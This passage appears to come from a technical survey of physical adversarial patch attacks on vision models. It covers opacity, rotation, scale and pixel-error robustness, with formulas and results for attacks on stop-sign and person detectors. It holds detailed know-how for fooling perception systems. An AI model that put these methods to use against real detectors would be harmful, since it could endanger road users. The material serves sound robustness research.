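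In simulation, a patch with eight spots reduced the average precision of YOLOv5, a detector from 2020, on stop signs from 95.17% to 52.7%. Average precision for the other classes fell to 82.69% from 100%, the value without a patch because YOLOv5's own detections served as the correct answers for those classes. When a screen was filmed through a real patch, the detector missed 42.27% of stop signs, against 20.57% with a patch of randomly chosen spots. The paper compares the 42.27% with the simulated fall of 42.47 points, but the first is the share of signs missed at a fixed confidence threshold, while the second is a fall in average precision, which covers all thresholds.

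They also varied α_max with eight spots:

| Average precision at a peak opacity of | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 93.85% | 70.13% | 51.75% | 38.61% | 36.55% |
| Other objects | 98.26% | 88.25% | 81.93% | 78.76% | 70.45% |

This is a comparison of designs, and Zolfi and colleagues did not present it as a test of opacity errors or optimise against such errors. Since they minimise a loss, the robust version swaps the max and the min:

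minimise over the spots' free parameters: maximum over e from −0.1 to 0.1 of loss(α_max + e)

This problem is also untested.

### What opacity sweeps imply about errors

Comparing patches designed for different opacities can still give a rough lower limit on the damage from an opacity error. Suppose a patch designed for an opacity of 0.4 ends up at 0.3. If the optimiser finds good solutions, this patch should do no better than one optimised for 0.3. The error should therefore reduce the attack's performance by at least the gap between the two designs, each measured at its intended opacity.

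Two other attacks allow the same calculation. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues, 2023) simulates a single translucent stripe across the image and searches over its position, width, colour and opacity to make a detector miss or misread traffic signs. The paper calls the last parameter "transparency", but a higher value means a more opaque stripe. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) darkens a triangular part of a road sign by multiplying its lightness by a factor k. This has the same effect on lightness as a black patch with an opacity of 1 − k. The average k measured in photographs of real shadows was 0.43, which corresponds to an opacity of 0.57.

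| Attack | Measure | Designed opacity | Designed for 0.1 less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfi and colleagues | stop-sign precision, lower is stronger | 52.70% at 0.4 | 70.13% at 0.3 | 17 points |
| Tiliwalidi and colleagues, narrowest stripe | success rate | 93.75% at 0.3 | 74.63% at 0.2 | 19 points |
| Zhong and colleagues, US signs | success rate | 97.95% at 0.55 | 93.18% at 0.45 | 5 points |
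| Zhong and colleagues, German signs | success rate | 88.97% at 0.55 | 84.25% at 0.45 | 5 points |

The more opaque attacks lose less, as the factor (a + e)/a suggests. The figure for the Translucent Patch may be too high, because its main result, with eight spots at an opacity of 0.4, looks unusually good. At that opacity, seven spots gave a precision of 65.01% and ten gave 53.11%, so eight should not have done better than ten. Between opacities of 0.3 and 0.5, precision falls by about 9 points per 0.1, which is a more cautious estimate.

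A designer can reduce this loss by aiming for a higher opacity. With the narrowest stripe, the success rate of Tiliwalidi and colleagues is 98.53% at an opacity of 0.5 and 96.69% at 0.4, a drop of about 2 points. The main drawback is a more visible patch. Their claim that the attack is strong "even in worst-case scenarios" refers to the weakest design they tried, which had a success rate of 40.07%, and not to the worst error. They averaged over changes such as rotation, dimming, noise and shifts, but did not list opacity.

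The closest thing to a real error test is in *RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which attacks classifiers with simulated patches of coloured light in simple shapes. The researchers optimised each shape's position, size, colour and opacity, then varied only the opacity, in steps of 0.01. As the opacity rose, the classifier's confidence in the correct class fell and more attacks succeeded. For shapes of a single colour, the error that weakens the attack most therefore seems to be the largest loss of opacity, and the inner problem may need only one model run, at a − 0.1. That may not hold for a detailed pattern or for an attack that needs one particular wrong class. The graphs cover the whole range of opacities and do not show separately the effect of a small error around each shape's own optimum. The search also stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, so some shapes may be only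 just opaque enough to work.

Zhong and colleagues included this kind of error in the optimisation by drawing a random k along with random changes in brightness, blur and perspective, and averaging the classifier's score over ten such samples and the original image. This is the average-case objective. Their tests do not separate the benefit of varying k from that of the other changes. A worst-case version would replace the average over k with the k that gives the highest confidence in the correct class, which is probably the lightest shadow in the range.

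### Watermarks with three unknowns

In Jia and Cao (2020), in *Adv-watermark*, the patch is an ordinary logo or line of text, and the attack can choose only its position and opacity. The logo's colours and size are fixed beforehand. If (u, v) is the logo's position and a its opacity, the problem is

minimise over u, v, a: P(correct class | blended image), with a below a set limit

In the experiments, the opacity a ranged from 100/255 to 200/255, or about 0.39 to 0.78. The search method needs only the classifier's probabilities. It keeps a population of candidate placements. Each candidate makes random jumps, and after each jump a local search looks nearby for a lower probability of the correct class. The method then mixes the improved candidate's position and opacity with those of the old one and keeps the result if it lowers that probability. It stops once the probability is low enough.

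Across five classifiers and five university logos, the average success rate was 97% when the logo covered 4/9 of the image and 69% when it covered 1/16. Without a population, the random jumps and local searches reached 96% and 61%, so the population helped more when the logo was small.

Jia and Cao tested whether the attack survives image compression and two methods for removing adversarial noise. With one university logo at its smallest size, the attack on ResNet101 still worked in 92% of cases after JPEG compression. Without a defence, the average success rate for the five logos at that size was 66%, so the 92% probably counts only images on which the attack had already succeeded. Compression changes pixel values but not the logo's position or overall opacity, and the experiments include no error in either.

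A program places a digital watermark exactly, so these errors arise only if someone edits or photographs the image afterwards. For that case, a tolerant version would solve

minimise over u, v, a: maximum over shifts of up to 3 pixels and opacity errors of up to 0.1 of P(correct class)

This is also untested, but it would be one of the easiest cases to try. Three errors give only eight corners to check for each candidate, and the search already works without gradients.

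### Visibility against success

An attacker who wants an unobtrusive patch can make it small or make it translucent. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* compares the two options. The patch has a mask M with its own opacity at every pixel, and its obtrusiveness is

PO = (sum of the mask's values) / (area)

A patch 45% as wide as the image with an average opacity of 0.25 has the same total mask value as an opaque patch 22.5% as wide. (Both totals have to be divided by the same area, because dividing each by its own patch's area would give every opaque patch a score of 1.) In the paper's earlier tests, success dropped sharply for opaque patches less than about 30% as wide as the image. Spreading the same total opacity over a larger area avoids that drop.

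The optimiser adjusts the colours p and the mask M together to minimise

L = (loss for the target class) + γ PO²

The weight γ starts high, so that the mask becomes faint early on, and falls each time the total loss has stayed low for several iterations. For every translucent patch, the team also optimised a smaller, opaque patch with the same obtrusiveness. They tested both kinds on 512 images with ResNet-50. The translucent patches generally succeeded at least as often as the opaque ones, though success depended strongly on the target class.

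This measure of obtrusiveness depends on opacity but not colour. What a person sees depends on m(p − x), so a nearly opaque patch in the colours of its background could be hard to notice and still get a high obtrusiveness score. The team acknowledge that they did not tie the measure to human perception.

*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024), on robots that navigate by camera, uses the opposite order, optimising the colours first, at constant opacity, and then the mask. Optimising both together can produce conflicting gradients early on. Both stages use projected gradients.

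The random transformations in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* cover the patch's size and location, and they move the patch and its mask together. They never change the opacity, and the tests include no opacity error. Since the opacity varies across the patch, a simple model of the error multiplies the whole mask by a factor c, with any value above 1 reduced to 1. The robust version would be

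minimise over p and M: maximum over c from 0.8 to 1.2 of [ mean loss for the target class with mask c M ] + γ PO(M)²

No published work seems to have tested an opacity penalty together with tolerance to translucency errors. The two would conflict, because the penalty removes any opacity the attack doesn't need, which leaves little margin for error. For a mask to match its current opacity after losing 20%, it would have to start 25% more opaque everywhere, which would make a squared penalty 56% larger.

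## What tolerance to rotation and distance costs

A patch that tolerates rotation may be weaker at its best angle. Two studies by overlapping teams measured this loss most directly. Both optimised their patches for average performance across transformations (expectation over transformation), so their results show the loss under that method.

### Widening the range of angles

*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* optimises patches over a limited range of transformations and tests them over the full range. It optimises one patch for each of 100 target classes drawn at random from ImageNet, with full access to a ResNet-50 classifier, and tests each patch on 512 images.

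In the rotation experiment, they fixed the patch's size, placed it at random and drew its angle from −θ to θ during optimisation. They repeated this with θ rising in steps of 36 degrees, then tested each patch over the full circle. Patches optimised over wide ranges had a lower peak but a higher average than those optimised over narrow ranges. The paper plots these results but gives no table of values.

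The program computes the loss on rotated copies but always updates the patch in its upright position. The team suggest that different regions of the patch may therefore work at different angles and compete with one another. In their explanation, a wide range of angles reduces this competition, so each region works over more angles but is less effective at any one.

### Size and location

Size mattered more than rotation or location. The team optimised some patches over sizes from a chosen value up to the maximum and others over sizes from the minimum up to a chosen value, then tested them all over every size. Patches optimised at large sizes tolerated shrinking better than patches optimised at small sizes tolerated enlargement. The team attributes this to large patches having so many pixels that the optimiser relies less on each one, so the pattern survives at low resolution.

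Even with the best training range, small patches remained much less effective than large ones. A rotated or shifted patch keeps about the same number of pixels, so the optimiser can compensate by training on more angles or positions. Halving a patch's width leaves a quarter of its pixels, and training on small sizes cannot restore them. The smaller patch loses fine detail and covers less of the object that the classifier would otherwise recognise.

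To choose patch locations, the team used saliency, a gradient-based estimate of how strongly each part of an image affects the classifier's output. They optimised patches at the most salient location, the least salient location or random locations, and tested each kind under all three rules. The table gives the average success rate for the 15 target classes that ranked in the middle by success.

| Optimised at | Tested at most salient | Tested at random | Tested at least salient |
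|---|---|---|---|
| Most salient location | 88.80% | 82.14% | 73.28% |
| Random locations | 89.74% | 84.17% | 76.67% |
| Least salient location | 72.92% | 65.26% | 88.54% |

Specialising in the most salient location gained nothing over random placement. Specialising in the least salient location gained 12 points there but lost 17 to 19 points elsewhere. Random placement had the best worst-case result of the three, at 76.67%.

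The team conclude that random placement reduces a patch's success only slightly. That holds for the 15 most successful classes, where patches optimised and tested at random locations succeeded 94.84% of the time, against 96.04% for patches optimised and tested at the most salient location. For the 15 least successful classes, though, patches trained at random locations succeeded 23.80% of the time at the least salient location, about half the 49.69% reached by patches specialised for that location.

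### Mean attack success over transformations

Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, extended the question to three dimensions. They simulated a flat patch in front of a camera and varied its roll (rotation within the image plane), its yaw (turning sideways, away from the camera) and its distance. Their measure is the mean attack success over transformations, or mAST:

mAST = average over target classes c of [ 1/(β − α) × ∫ from α to β of S_c(φ) dφ ]

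Here φ is the setting under test, such as the roll angle. The tested range runs from α to β, and S_c(φ) is the success rate of the patch for class c at φ. For each class, the formula averages the success rate over the range, so a patch that always works scores 1.

The model was again ResNet-50. Lennon and colleagues chose 15 target classes, of which five had done well in initial trials, five moderately and five badly. They tested each patch on 320 images. Unless the table lists other values, roll and yaw were 0 and the distance was 7 metres. These metres are useful only for comparing distances within the experiment.

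| Varied | Range during optimisation | Top five classes | Middle five | Bottom five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | none | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| | ±45° | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| | ±90° | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| | ±180° | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Yaw | none | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| | ±20° | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| | ±40° | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| | ±60° | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Distance | 7 m only | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
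| | 6 to 8 m | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| | 5 to 9 m | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| | 4 to 10 m | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Without rotation in the optimisation, patches for the top and middle classes succeeded nearly 100% of the time at 0 degrees, but their success rate dropped as soon as the patch rotated. Their score of 0.08 over the full circle is what a patch would get if it always worked within about 14 degrees of upright and never outside that range. For the middle classes, patches optimised over the full circle succeeded roughly 40% to 80% of the time at every angle. Their success rate at the upright position was 20 to 60 percentage points lower, but they worked fairly often upside down.

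Yaw did much less harm than roll to patches that were not trained for rotation. Their score of 0.34 over a range of 180 degrees is equivalent to always working within about 31 degrees of a frontal view and never beyond that. The difference is probably geometric. Rolling a patch 50 pixels wide by 30 degrees moves its corners by 18 pixels, while a yaw of 30 degrees moves its sides inwards by only about 3 pixels, ignoring perspective.

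Beyond 60 degrees of yaw, success dropped steeply, and by 70 degrees it was zero in almost every case, whatever the training range. Lennon and colleagues attribute this to foreshortening, because at 70 degrees the patch appears about a third of its true width. Even a patch that worked perfectly up to 70 degrees would score only 0.78.

Training on more distances helped all three groups, including the bottom one. Larger patches still did better than smaller ones within the same training range, consistent with the earlier finding about size.

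Lennon and colleagues state that a wider range led to gains in all experiments, and contrast this with the earlier study. But in their table, the middle classes scored the same for ±90 and ±180 degrees of roll, and the bottom classes did slightly worse at the widest roll and yaw ranges. The two studies also differ less than this contrast suggests, since both found a higher average and, for roll, a lower peak with wider ranges.

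### Testing the idea of competing regions

Some of these results fit the proposed mechanism. If regions of a patch specialise in different angles, its success curve should have several peaks, as Lennon and colleagues report for roll. The mechanism would also explain why, in their results, a wider range lowered the peak for roll but not for yaw, where it instead extended the interval with at least 90% success. A patch seen from 20 or 40 degrees to the side is the same upright pattern, only narrower, so a region that works from the front can often work there too.

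The mechanism does not explain why the loss depends so much on the target class. With training over the full circle of rotations, the top classes averaged 0.81 and the middle ones 0.49. An object that looks similar from every angle may need fewer specialised regions, but neither study tested this. The direct test would be to cover parts of a patch and see which regions the classifier relies on at each angle.

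Patches that tolerate rotation may be less effective partly because they were optimised too little. Lennon and colleagues optimised every patch on 200 batches of 32 images, or 6,400 images. For a patch without rotation, all 6,400 are used at one angle, while a patch for the full circle gets about 18 per degree. If longer runs closed part of the gap, that part would be due to limited computation rather than an unavoidable effect of tolerance.

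A newer result also suggests that tolerance need not lower a patch's peak effectiveness. Yuan and Zhang varied the strength of the random transformations used to design patches in reconstructed real scenes. Patches designed without transformations hardly worked away from their original view. Strong transformations considerably widened the range of distances and angles at which the patches worked, and very strong ones brought no consistent further gain. Near the original view, though, very strong transformations did as well as strong ones or slightly better. Geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and perspective accounted for most of the benefit, while blur and noise alone achieved almost nothing.

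Attacks that cover a whole vehicle with a pattern provide evidence that views compete. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, point out that gradients from different viewing angles can cancel when the optimiser adds them. Their method sorts the views by loss, from hardest to easiest. It keeps the hardest view's gradient whole, removes from each later gradient the part that lies along the earlier ones, and averages the resulting gradients.

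In the earlier tilt example, the left tilt had the gradient (3, 1) and the right tilt had (−1, 1), and following their plain average left the objective at the right tilt unchanged. Suppose the right tilt is the harder one. The sorted method keeps (−1, 1) and changes (3, 1) to (2, 2), which is perpendicular to (−1, 1). The average of (−1, 1) and (2, 2) is (0.5, 1.5), which raises the objective by 3 at the left tilt and by 1 at the right tilt.

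The later gradients are all perpendicular to the hardest view's gradient, so they cannot cancel its progress. A small enough step therefore always improves the hardest view in the sample, though it can make an easier view worse. The method is a compromise between optimising the average and optimising the worst case, and it protects only the hardest of the views it samples. Liang and colleagues report average gains in attack success over earlier methods of 13.46% across distances and 11.03% across angles. These gains include the effect of a separate change, which copies gradients to nearby points of the pattern that the rendered picture had skipped.

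### What the average hides about the worst angle

For the middle classes, roll ranges of ±90 and ±180 degrees gave almost the same mAST, 0.50 and 0.49. The patches with the full range never scored much below 0.4. The mAST does not show whether those with the narrower range did as well or failed completely beyond 90 degrees.

For the top classes, the score does set a minimum success rate outside the training range. Training covered angles within ±45 degrees, a quarter of the circle, so perfect success there would contribute 0.25 to the score. The actual score was 0.49, so the patches must have succeeded at least 32% of the time, on average, at the other angles. They could still have always failed at some of those angles.

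The patches that Yuan and Zhang tested succeeded in 45.26% of real photographs across seven scenes, but in only 0.19% of those taken from less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees to the side.

An average over all 15 classes also hides that some targets were nearly unattainable. The five least successful classes in the table above scored 0.02 for full-circle roll and 0.20 for the widest range of distances.

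Lennon and colleagues also varied roll and yaw together, and concluded that the two barely interact because each affected the patch much as it did alone. Their effects can still compound. If a certain roll and a certain yaw each halve the success rate independently, together they cut it to a quarter. The test used a 21 by 21 grid of settings, with neighbouring roll angles at least 18 degrees apart, so it could not have found a narrow pocket of failures like those Engstrom and colleagues saw for whole images.

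### What a worst-case version would change

Lennon and colleagues consider only average performance and leave the worst case to future work, but their figures allow an estimate of what worst-case optimisation could achieve. A patch's lowest success rate cannot exceed its average. For the middle classes, the average over the full circle is about 0.5. If that is near the best any patch can reach, a patch optimised for its worst angle could not exceed about 0.5 at that angle. The patches optimised for the average already reached about 0.4 at their weakest angle, so worst-case optimisation could raise that rate by at most about 10 percentage points. The better angles, some of them near 0.8, would probably drop towards 0.5.

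This inference assumes that the optimiser had come close to the best average. The range of 0.4 to 0.8 describes the group, so an individual class might have a much weaker angle and more to gain. The top classes could also have more to gain, since an average of 0.81 leaves room for a few bad angles.

For yaw, the jitter set would have to stop well short of 70 degrees, because practically no patch works beyond that.

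Neither study measured how much attack success is lost by making a patch tolerate the small rotations that occur when someone places it slightly crookedly. The smallest roll range was 36 degrees in one study and 45 in the other, and tolerating only 5 degrees might reduce success far less. This could be tested by optimising patches for 0, 2, 5 and 10 degrees and reporting each patch's success at 0 degrees and its lowest success within 10.

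### Superpixel patches for changes of scale

Changes of scale weaken a patch because resizing averages neighbouring pixels, which erases fine patterns as a half-pixel shift does. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) prevent such patterns from forming by building the patch from superpixels, groups of nearby pixels that share one colour. Their patches are meant to stop the detector YOLOv2 from finding people.

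At every optimisation step, a clustering algorithm assigns each pixel to the cluster centre closest in position and colour, then gives all pixels in a cluster their mean colour. The cluster boundaries can therefore move as the patch improves, whereas earlier work fixed them in advance. To compute gradients through the clustering, Bagley and colleagues treat the assignment of pixels to clusters as constant, so each pixel receives the mean gradient of its cluster. If two neighbours in a cluster have gradients of +1 and −1, both receive 0, so a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel cannot develop.

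The table gives YOLOv2's average precision on a standard collection of photographs of people. A lower value means a stronger attack. The value without a patch is 100% because the detector's own output served as the correct answer.

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 92.23% |
| AdvPatch, an established patch against person detectors | 24.97% |
| AdvPatch without its penalty on unprintable colours | 44.60% |
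| Finished patch, clustered afterwards | 30.64% |
| Superpixels, 4,000 clusters | 22.23% |
| Superpixels, 3,600 clusters | 16.28% |

In this test the superpixel patches were stronger than AdvPatch despite the restriction, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The two superpixel patches differ only in having 4,000 or 3,600 clusters, and Bagley and colleagues found no further improvement beyond about 1,000, yet the patches' scores are 6 points apart. The weaker one beats AdvPatch by 2.7 points, so a second run of either method might change the order. Bagley and colleagues also tried many settings before reporting these two. The superpixel patches use no colour penalty, and they beat the version of AdvPatch without the penalty by 22 and 28 points.

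Both superpixel patches beat AdvPatch on six of seven detectors that the optimisation had not used, mostly by a few points, and lost on the seventh, YOLOv5s. None of these figures separates large patches from small ones, so the evidence for tolerance to scale comes from the camera tests. Bagley and colleagues showed each patch on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, 2 to 9 metres from the camera. The superpixel patches did better than AdvPatch at most distances, and all the patches weakened as distance grew, with large irregular jumps. With real people who moved and turned, the patches failed in most cases.

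### Angle-robust patches from image generators

*AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies patches made by text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description. Earlier work had shown that object detectors recognise some generated pictures as stop signs even when the shape, colour or lettering is wrong. These patches mostly worked only from the front. Adding a request to the description that the picture be detectable from many angles made them less effective. For unaltered stop signs, the average success over all angles fell from 60.35% to between 34.31% and 49.90%, depending on where in the description the request appeared.

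AngleRoCL instead learns a new "word", a list of numbers that the generator reads like any other word in the description. The program generates a picture, warps it to imitate a view from the side and runs YOLOv5 on the result. It then adjusts the numbers to lower the loss

10 × max(0.8 − detector's confidence, 0)

averaged over nine angles from −75 to 75 degrees. A view with a confidence of 0.9 contributes nothing to the loss, one with 0.5 contributes 3, and one with 0.1 contributes 7. The objective is still an average, but the optimiser gains nothing by improving views that already succeed, so its effort goes to the failing ones.

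The measure averages the success rate over viewing angles, much like mAST. Across five detectors and six background scenes, with angles from −90 to 90 degrees, the new word raised the average from 23.79% to 36.02% for one existing generation method and from 26.26% to 32.51% for another. In photographs of printed patches, taken at 15 angles up to 70 degrees either side, the averages rose from 28.37% to 51.75% and from 22.72% to 65.86%. The photographs leave out the most extreme angles, and the team chose which 25 pairs of patches to print, so the printed patches' higher scores do not show that printing helped.

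For comparison, the team optimised a patch's pixels directly over the same nine angles. That patch did very well at those angles and on the detector used in the optimisation, but poorly at other angles and on other detectors, where the learned word kept its effect. A worst-case objective over a short list of angles could have the same weakness. It would guarantee a result at the nine angles but not at 45 degrees, which lies between two of them. A simple check is to test at angles that the optimiser never used.

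AngleRoCL learns at one fixed distance, but success can change with distance. A further experiment compared generated pictures that filled about 30% of the scene with the same pictures at about 5%. The success of ordinary stop signs fell only from 91.73% to 87.34%, while that of signs with the wrong shape fell from 51.71% to 20.42% and that of signs with the wrong colour from 67.75% to 52.73%. Success rose from 68.61% to 73.01% for signs with an unusual painted pattern, perhaps because the pattern was harder to see from farther away.

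## Worst-case errors in the patch's own pixels

A patch can sit exactly where its designer intended and still reach the model in slightly wrong colours, because of sensor noise, changing light or an imprecise copy. The jitter then falls on the patch's pixel values p, and the problem becomes

maximise over p: W(p), where W(p) = minimum over e in E of J(p + e)

Here e contains an error for each colour value, and E limits the size of e. Some methods limit each error separately, for instance to 16/255, or about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1. Others limit the length of e, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to a number ρ. For a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels, an error of length 1 could change all 7,500 values by about 0.012 each or a single value by 1.

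A flat region is a neighbourhood of pixel patterns in which J hardly drops. Suppose the worst error in E lowers J from 10 to 2 for pattern A, but only from 8 to 7 for pattern B. B lies in a flat region and has the better worst case. Flatness alone does not make a patch effective, since a plain grey patch with no effect on the model is also flat. W equals J(p) minus the worst drop, so it accounts for both J(p) and flatness.

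### Reverse adversarial perturbation

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, also looked for flat regions, but to make attacks transfer, so that an image altered to fool one classifier, the surrogate, also fools others that the attacker cannot inspect. They argue that loss surfaces differ slightly between classifiers. An image at the bottom of a narrow dip in the surrogate's loss may lie outside the corresponding dip in another model's loss, whereas an image in a broad, flat region probably still fools the other model.

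Like Wang and colleagues, they changed every pixel of an image slightly instead of pasting in a patch. Their problem has two levels:

outer: minimise over x' the loss L(G(x' + n)), with every value of x' within 16/255 of the original image

inner: n = the change, of at most b in every value, that maximises L(x' + n)

L is low when the attack succeeds, and G is an optional random transformation such as resizing. The inner change works against the attack, hence the name reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP). The inner formula leaves out G, so the program searches for the noise that most weakens the attack on the untransformed image, then applies it before the transformation.

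The inner loop starts at n = 0 and repeats this step T times:

n ← n + (b/T) × sign of the slope of L at x' + n

The T inner steps of size b/T add up to at most b, so the inner loop needs no clipping. The outer step then computes the gradient at x' + n, moves x' by 2/255 against the gradient's sign, and clips the result to the allowed range around the original image. Qin and colleagues set b to 12/255 for two of the simpler attacks and 16/255 for the rest. Their inner steps are 2/255, so the inner loop takes six or eight steps.

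They ran 400 outer iterations but switched the inner loop on only at iteration 100. They started it late because, they say, an early attack barely fools even the surrogate, so there is little success to protect yet. In trials with the inner loop on from the beginning, success was slightly lower at first than without it, but much higher later. Even with the late start, a run computes 2,200 to 2,800 gradients, compared with 400 without the inner loop.

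With b = 16/255, one of the allowed errors restores the original image and removes the attack, because the altered image differs from the original by at most 16/255 in each value. For any attack within these limits, the exact solution to the inner problem therefore leaves the attacker no better off than with no attack. RAP's eight steps uphill from x' usually end at a different error. In practice, RAP steers the attack away from narrow dips, without any guarantee over the whole set of errors. A patch has this problem to a lesser degree, because its colours may differ from the background by much more than the noise.

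Qin and colleagues checked flatness by moving finished images in a random direction and plotting the loss, which changed less for attacks with RAP than for the same attacks without it. A random direction is a milder test than the worst direction. In a transfer test, they reported a 22% improvement over a competing method in making Google's Cloud Vision service give a chosen wrong answer. These results date from 2022 and concern the models of that time.

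### What later work found

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared RAP with newer attacks. It built attacks on four surrogates and tested each on seven other image classifiers from the 2010s. The first column of results below is the average over these 28 pairs. The last two columns are for attacks built on ResNet-50, one against a defence that adds random noise to its input and the other against a defence that tries to clean the image before classifying it.

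| Attack | What it seeks | Outer steps | Other models | Noise defence | Cleaning defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | high loss only | 10 | 57.9% | 25.6% | 19.4% |
| RAP | a good worst point nearby | 400 | 77.7% | 32.1% | 4.0% |
| FEM | a good average nearby | 10 | 86.2% | 36.4% | 72.2% |
| PGN | gentle slopes nearby | 10 | 88.2% | 48.1% | 62.5% |
| MEF, short run | a good average in the worst neighbourhood | 10 | 89.9% | 49.2% | 80.6% |
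| MEF, long run | the same | 20 | 94.8% | 51.5% | 83.0% |

PGN (penalising gradient norm) comes from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023). MEF (maximin expected flatness) is Qiu and colleagues' own method.

RAP transferred about 20 points better than the plain attack, but it ran 40 times as many outer steps. FEM, which only averages over random nearby points, transferred 8.5 points better than RAP in a much shorter run. Against the noise defence, the closest thing in the table to a test of tolerance to pixel errors, RAP did better than the plain attack but worse than all the others. Against the cleaning defence, a filter designed to remove the pattern, RAP did worse than the plain attack.

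Qiu and colleagues attribute RAP's weakness to instability. They measured the similarity between the gradients of successive updates, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. After the success rate had levelled off, the similarity was 0.10 for RAP and 0.25 for PGN, compared with 0.38 and 0.88 for two attacks that average. RAP's worst point jumps around from one step to the next, and the updates zigzag after it, as in the example of the left and right tilts. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has over 268,000 colour values, so the worst point can jump in far more directions than in that example.

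In a test on 100 images, Qiu and colleagues solved the inner problem of their objective with one to four gradient steps, and found that more steps slowed convergence and lowered the transfer rate. These versions reached 84% to 90% after 100 outer steps, while a shortcut that reuses old gradients reached 90% to 98% within 10.

Their objective puts an average inside the minimum:

maximise over x': minimum over c within 32/255 of x' of [ mean of J over points within 2.4/255 of c ]

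The program draws 20 random points around x', shifts each by 2.4/255 using the gradient left over from the previous outer step, and averages the 20 new gradients. The inner search therefore requires no gradients of its own. The short run takes 200 gradients and the long one 400, the same as PGN. (The abstract gives gains over PGN of 4% and 8%, but on the 28 pairs the gains are 1.75 and 6.66 percentage points.)

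The method may do little worst-case searching. The shift is small compared with the range from which the program draws the points, so the method is close to a plain average over a wide neighbourhood. The shift also has opposite signs in the paper's two listings. One subtracts it, which weakens the attack at each point, as a worst-case search should. The other, for the complete attack, adds it, so if the complete attack ran as listed, its points moved towards stronger attacks.

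Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, move the points that way on purpose. They object that attacks such as PGN pay for flatness with strength. In their plots of the loss around altered images, PGN's surface is flatter but its peak is lower, which they blame on averaging gradients from independent random points. Their method takes the samples one after another. Each new point lies a random distance from the current image, in the direction of the previous sample's gradient:

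sample i = x' + |r| × sign(gradient at sample i − 1)

where r is random noise. RAP evaluates the gradient at a point where the attack is weak, and this method evaluates it where the attack is probably stronger. Niu and colleagues report a flat surface with a higher peak. For tolerance to pixel errors, the relevant figure would be the lowest value of J near the finished image, which neither a transfer rate nor the height of the peak provides.

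Researchers disagree about whether flatness causes transfer. The PGN paper acknowledges that it has no theoretical explanation for the link. Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, call the link a "prevailing belief", and Qiu and colleagues accuse them of wrongly concluding that flatness hardly matters. Qiu and colleagues' theorem puts an upper limit on the difference between two models' losses on an altered image. The limit is a sum of terms for the flatness on each model and for how much the models disagree nearby. But the difference is also small when the alteration affects neither model, so the theorem doesn't show that a flat attack succeeds. Their claim that flatness on the surrogate is "both necessary and sufficient" for better transfer goes well beyond what this upper limit shows.

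### P-SAM

Physical sharpness-aware minimisation, or P-SAM, is a 2026 method that applies the idea to patches, in attacks on the camera-guided robot models described earlier. There seems to be no paper on it yet, only a project website, so its construction is of more interest than its claims. In terms of the attack objective, it solves

maximise over p: mean over scenes x and viewpoints t of [ minimum over e of length at most ρ of J(p + e; x, t) ]

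The outer mean is taken over random changes of size, angle, perspective and brightness, which is expectation over transformation. The minimum is taken over small errors in the patch's pixels. P-SAM therefore optimises for the worst case over pixel errors but only for the average case over the other changes, so a patch that fails at a few viewing angles can still score well.

Because the minimum is inside the mean, each scene and viewpoint has its own worst-case error. This suits sensor noise, which changes from one picture to the next. It is too pessimistic for errors in the printed colours, which are the same in every picture, so the minimum over them should be outside the mean, as with the opacity error of a fixed sticker. P-SAM's stated purpose covers both kinds of error. Its pseudocode appears to compute one error pattern for a whole batch of views, although the formula has one per view.

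*When Robots Obey the Patch*, by Lu, Yu and colleagues, uses a similar nesting for the same type of model. The inner problem finds small, nearly invisible noise for each input image that weakens the attack, and the outer problem improves one patch over random placements. The aim is again to make the patch transfer to other models. The noise imitates the effect of a surrogate trained to resist attacks, so that the patch doesn't depend on features specific to one surrogate.

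### One step instead of an inner loop

P-SAM replaces the inner loop with a single calculation. It is based on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021 for training neural networks. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) explains that SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the network's weights, in the hope that flat minima generalise better to new data. SAM estimates the worst point with a single calculation because finding it exactly is computationally intractable, according to *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026).

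The shortcut treats J as a straight slope near p. If g is the gradient of J at p, then for small e

J(p + e) ≈ J(p) + g · e

The product g · e equals the length of g times the length of e times the cosine of the angle between them. It is lowest when e is as long as allowed and points exactly against g, so that the cosine is −1:

e\* = −ρ g / ||g||

and the estimated worst case is J(p) − ρ ||g||. With g = (3, 4), for example, the gradient has length 5. For ρ = 0.1 the worst error is (−0.06, −0.08), and J drops by about 0.5. (P-SAM minimises a loss, so its formula has a plus sign.) If the limit applied to each value separately, the worst error would be −ρ times the sign of each entry of g, as in RAP's inner steps.

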